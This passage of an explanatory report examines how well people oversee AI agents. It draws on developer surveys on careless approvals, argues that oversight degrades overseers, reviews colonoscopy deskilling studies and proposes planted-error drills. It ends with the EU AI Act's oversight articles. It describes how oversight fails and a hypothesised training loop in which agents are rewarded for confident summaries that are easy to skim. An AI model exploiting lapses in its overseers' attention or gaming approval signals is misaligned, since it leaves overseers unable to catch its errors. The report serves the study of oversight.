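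The reasons for interrupting are only weak evidence that experienced users are watching for danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical information or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but danger was not among Anthropic's five most common reasons. Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. People may be watching closely for mistakes in the work while paying less attention to security. They also can't interrupt in time if the agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

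People may also intervene less because the agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Like approval rates, intervention counts are a poor measure of vigilance unless we know how many interventions were needed.

### What developers say about their own habits

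Salerno and colleagues asked people how their behaviour had changed, in 18 interviews and a survey with 115 replies. Besides the third who had become less careful about permission requests, 31.8% said they step back after an agent has performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but then "stopped caring". Another described skipping review with three hours left before a deadline, which fits the idea that complacency depends on competing work. Experience can also make people warier, as it did for an interviewee who had read "horror stories" about agents.

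These are people's recollections, which may not describe their behaviour accurately. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the figure ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. These are not error rates, because approving a familiar action quickly can be reasonable.

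Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not reliably careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review.

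Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to check agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether people had become less careful or had always worked that way.

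### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the decline affects more than people's habits, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than people can follow, so its users take shortcuts, such as assuming that it will do what its plan says. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice and lose track of what is happening. If a company then trains its models on users' careless approvals, it may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer.

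There is good evidence that people supervise agents poorly, but much less that supervising makes them worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research from other fields and on people's accounts of their own experience. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but a difference in brain activity doesn't show that someone has become worse at catching errors. They present no measurements of how many errors the same people caught before and after months of supervising agents.

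They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that an agent's user has to authorise actions while a complicated plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect the task to be hard, but it doesn't show that long use makes people worse at it. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

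The training loop is also a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It depends on developers treating approval as a sign of quality. Developers could weaken the loop by comparing approvals with independent checks of whether the actions were right.

### Little direct evidence of lost security skills

No long-term study appears to have tested how well people spot phishing or dangerous commands unaided after months of AI help. The closest evidence concerns fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people readily used an AI's help to judge news items but did not learn its methods. One group, 27% of participants, said they had become better at spotting fakes while their measured performance declined. They got worse mainly at recognising fake items, while their recognition of genuine ones held steady. If the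 same happened in security, people would miss more threats without raising more false alarms, so they might not notice the decline.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes large experiments with arithmetic and reading in which people who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so the result probably reflects a loss of effort more than a loss of ability. A loss of effort could be just as harmful to security, since an attack can succeed because someone gave up on checking.

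How people use an assistant also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI. Those who asked for help did worse once they lost access, but their later skill was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked.

### Two colonoscopy studies with different results

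Medicine has better measurements because hospitals routinely record what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that may become cancer, such as adenomas. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

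This could be skill loss, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Skill loss would also be expected to reduce the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly.

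A Norwegian trial followed doctors performing colonoscopies through three phases, with AI available only in the second. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
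|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group after adjusting for differences between patients and procedures. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five percentage points. The six-point fall in the Polish study is just outside that range, although the two teams counted different growths.

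The trial is the stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out skill loss. AI made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it. The seven less experienced doctors would probably have improved with practice anyway, and the trial had no group without AI to show by how much. Three of the seven also did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

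### How far this applies to security

Looking for phishing is like looking for growths, because both require noticing something unusual among much that is normal. But a doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel and so keeps practising. Someone who reads only an assistant's summaries no longer inspects senders and links, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did. Attackers also adapt, unlike growths, so a person who stopped checking email two years ago may be out of date even if she remembers everything she knew.

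Even a real loss of skill need not leave her less safe. Suppose the assistant catches a share *A* of threats, she used to catch a share *s*, and she can now catch only *s′* unaided. If she relies entirely on the assistant when it is available and faces a share *u* of threats without it, she is worse off than before when

*u* > (*A* − *s*) / (*A* − *s′*).

In an invented example, an assistant catches 80% of threats, and a user who used to catch 60% on her own now catches 40%. She is worse off overall only if she faces more than half of all threats without the assistant. If attackers learned to evade the assistant and its catch rate fell to 65%, she would be worse off if she faced more than 20% of threats without it. The loss of skill matters most for people who often have to work without the assistant, or whose assistant misses many threats.

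### Drills and practice without the assistant

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer catches them. Unlike an approval rate, this measures vigilance directly. It could also reduce the prevalence effect. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, adding nine fake dangerous prompts raises the share that should be refused from 0.1% to about 1%. The software would have to make sure that approving a fake did nothing, as Anthropic did in its trial.

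A few drills give only a rough estimate of one person's vigilance. Someone who catches five out of ten drills could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, so the results are more useful for a whole team. People may also learn that alarming requests are usually drills and take real ones less seriously. Telling them immediately what they missed might help, but it wouldn't remove that risk.

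Another proposal is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. An employee could judge some archived emails each month before seeing the assistant's verdicts, which would give her practice without exposing her to live attacks. The puzzle experiment supports letting people try first. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* also cites an experiment in which AI help during maths practice hurt students' later unaided work, though a tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm. Neither experiment tested whether regular practice without AI preserves security skills over months.

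Mitchell and colleagues also propose giving people breaks, rotating them between tasks and tracking how long they spend on reviews. Breaks should help with fading attention, but they won't remove an old rule that allows every Python command. Software could address that by making broad permissions expire unless the user renews them. Tracking review times could reveal a decline in vigilance, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Employees who know they are being timed could also just wait before clicking.

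Organisations may need to set some limits for everyone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely and which need approval. They also suggest reviewing records of agents' actions, which only 20% of the developers reported doing.

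### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably qualify, but managing a personal inbox or writing ordinary code would not by itself make an agent high-risk.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system.

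Organisations that use these systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If long use does erode skills, an overseer who was competent when appointed may not stay competent, so employers have a reason to test and retrain people.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation also rewrote the Act's broader duty on AI literacy. Providers and organisations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

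Knowing about automation bias gives people modest protection against it. Developers who knew about incidents were no more careful in approving actions, and most people in the HAT-Lab experiment did not report noticing its opening disclaimer. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which could justify testing whether overseers catch planted errors, but it sets no minimum catch rate.
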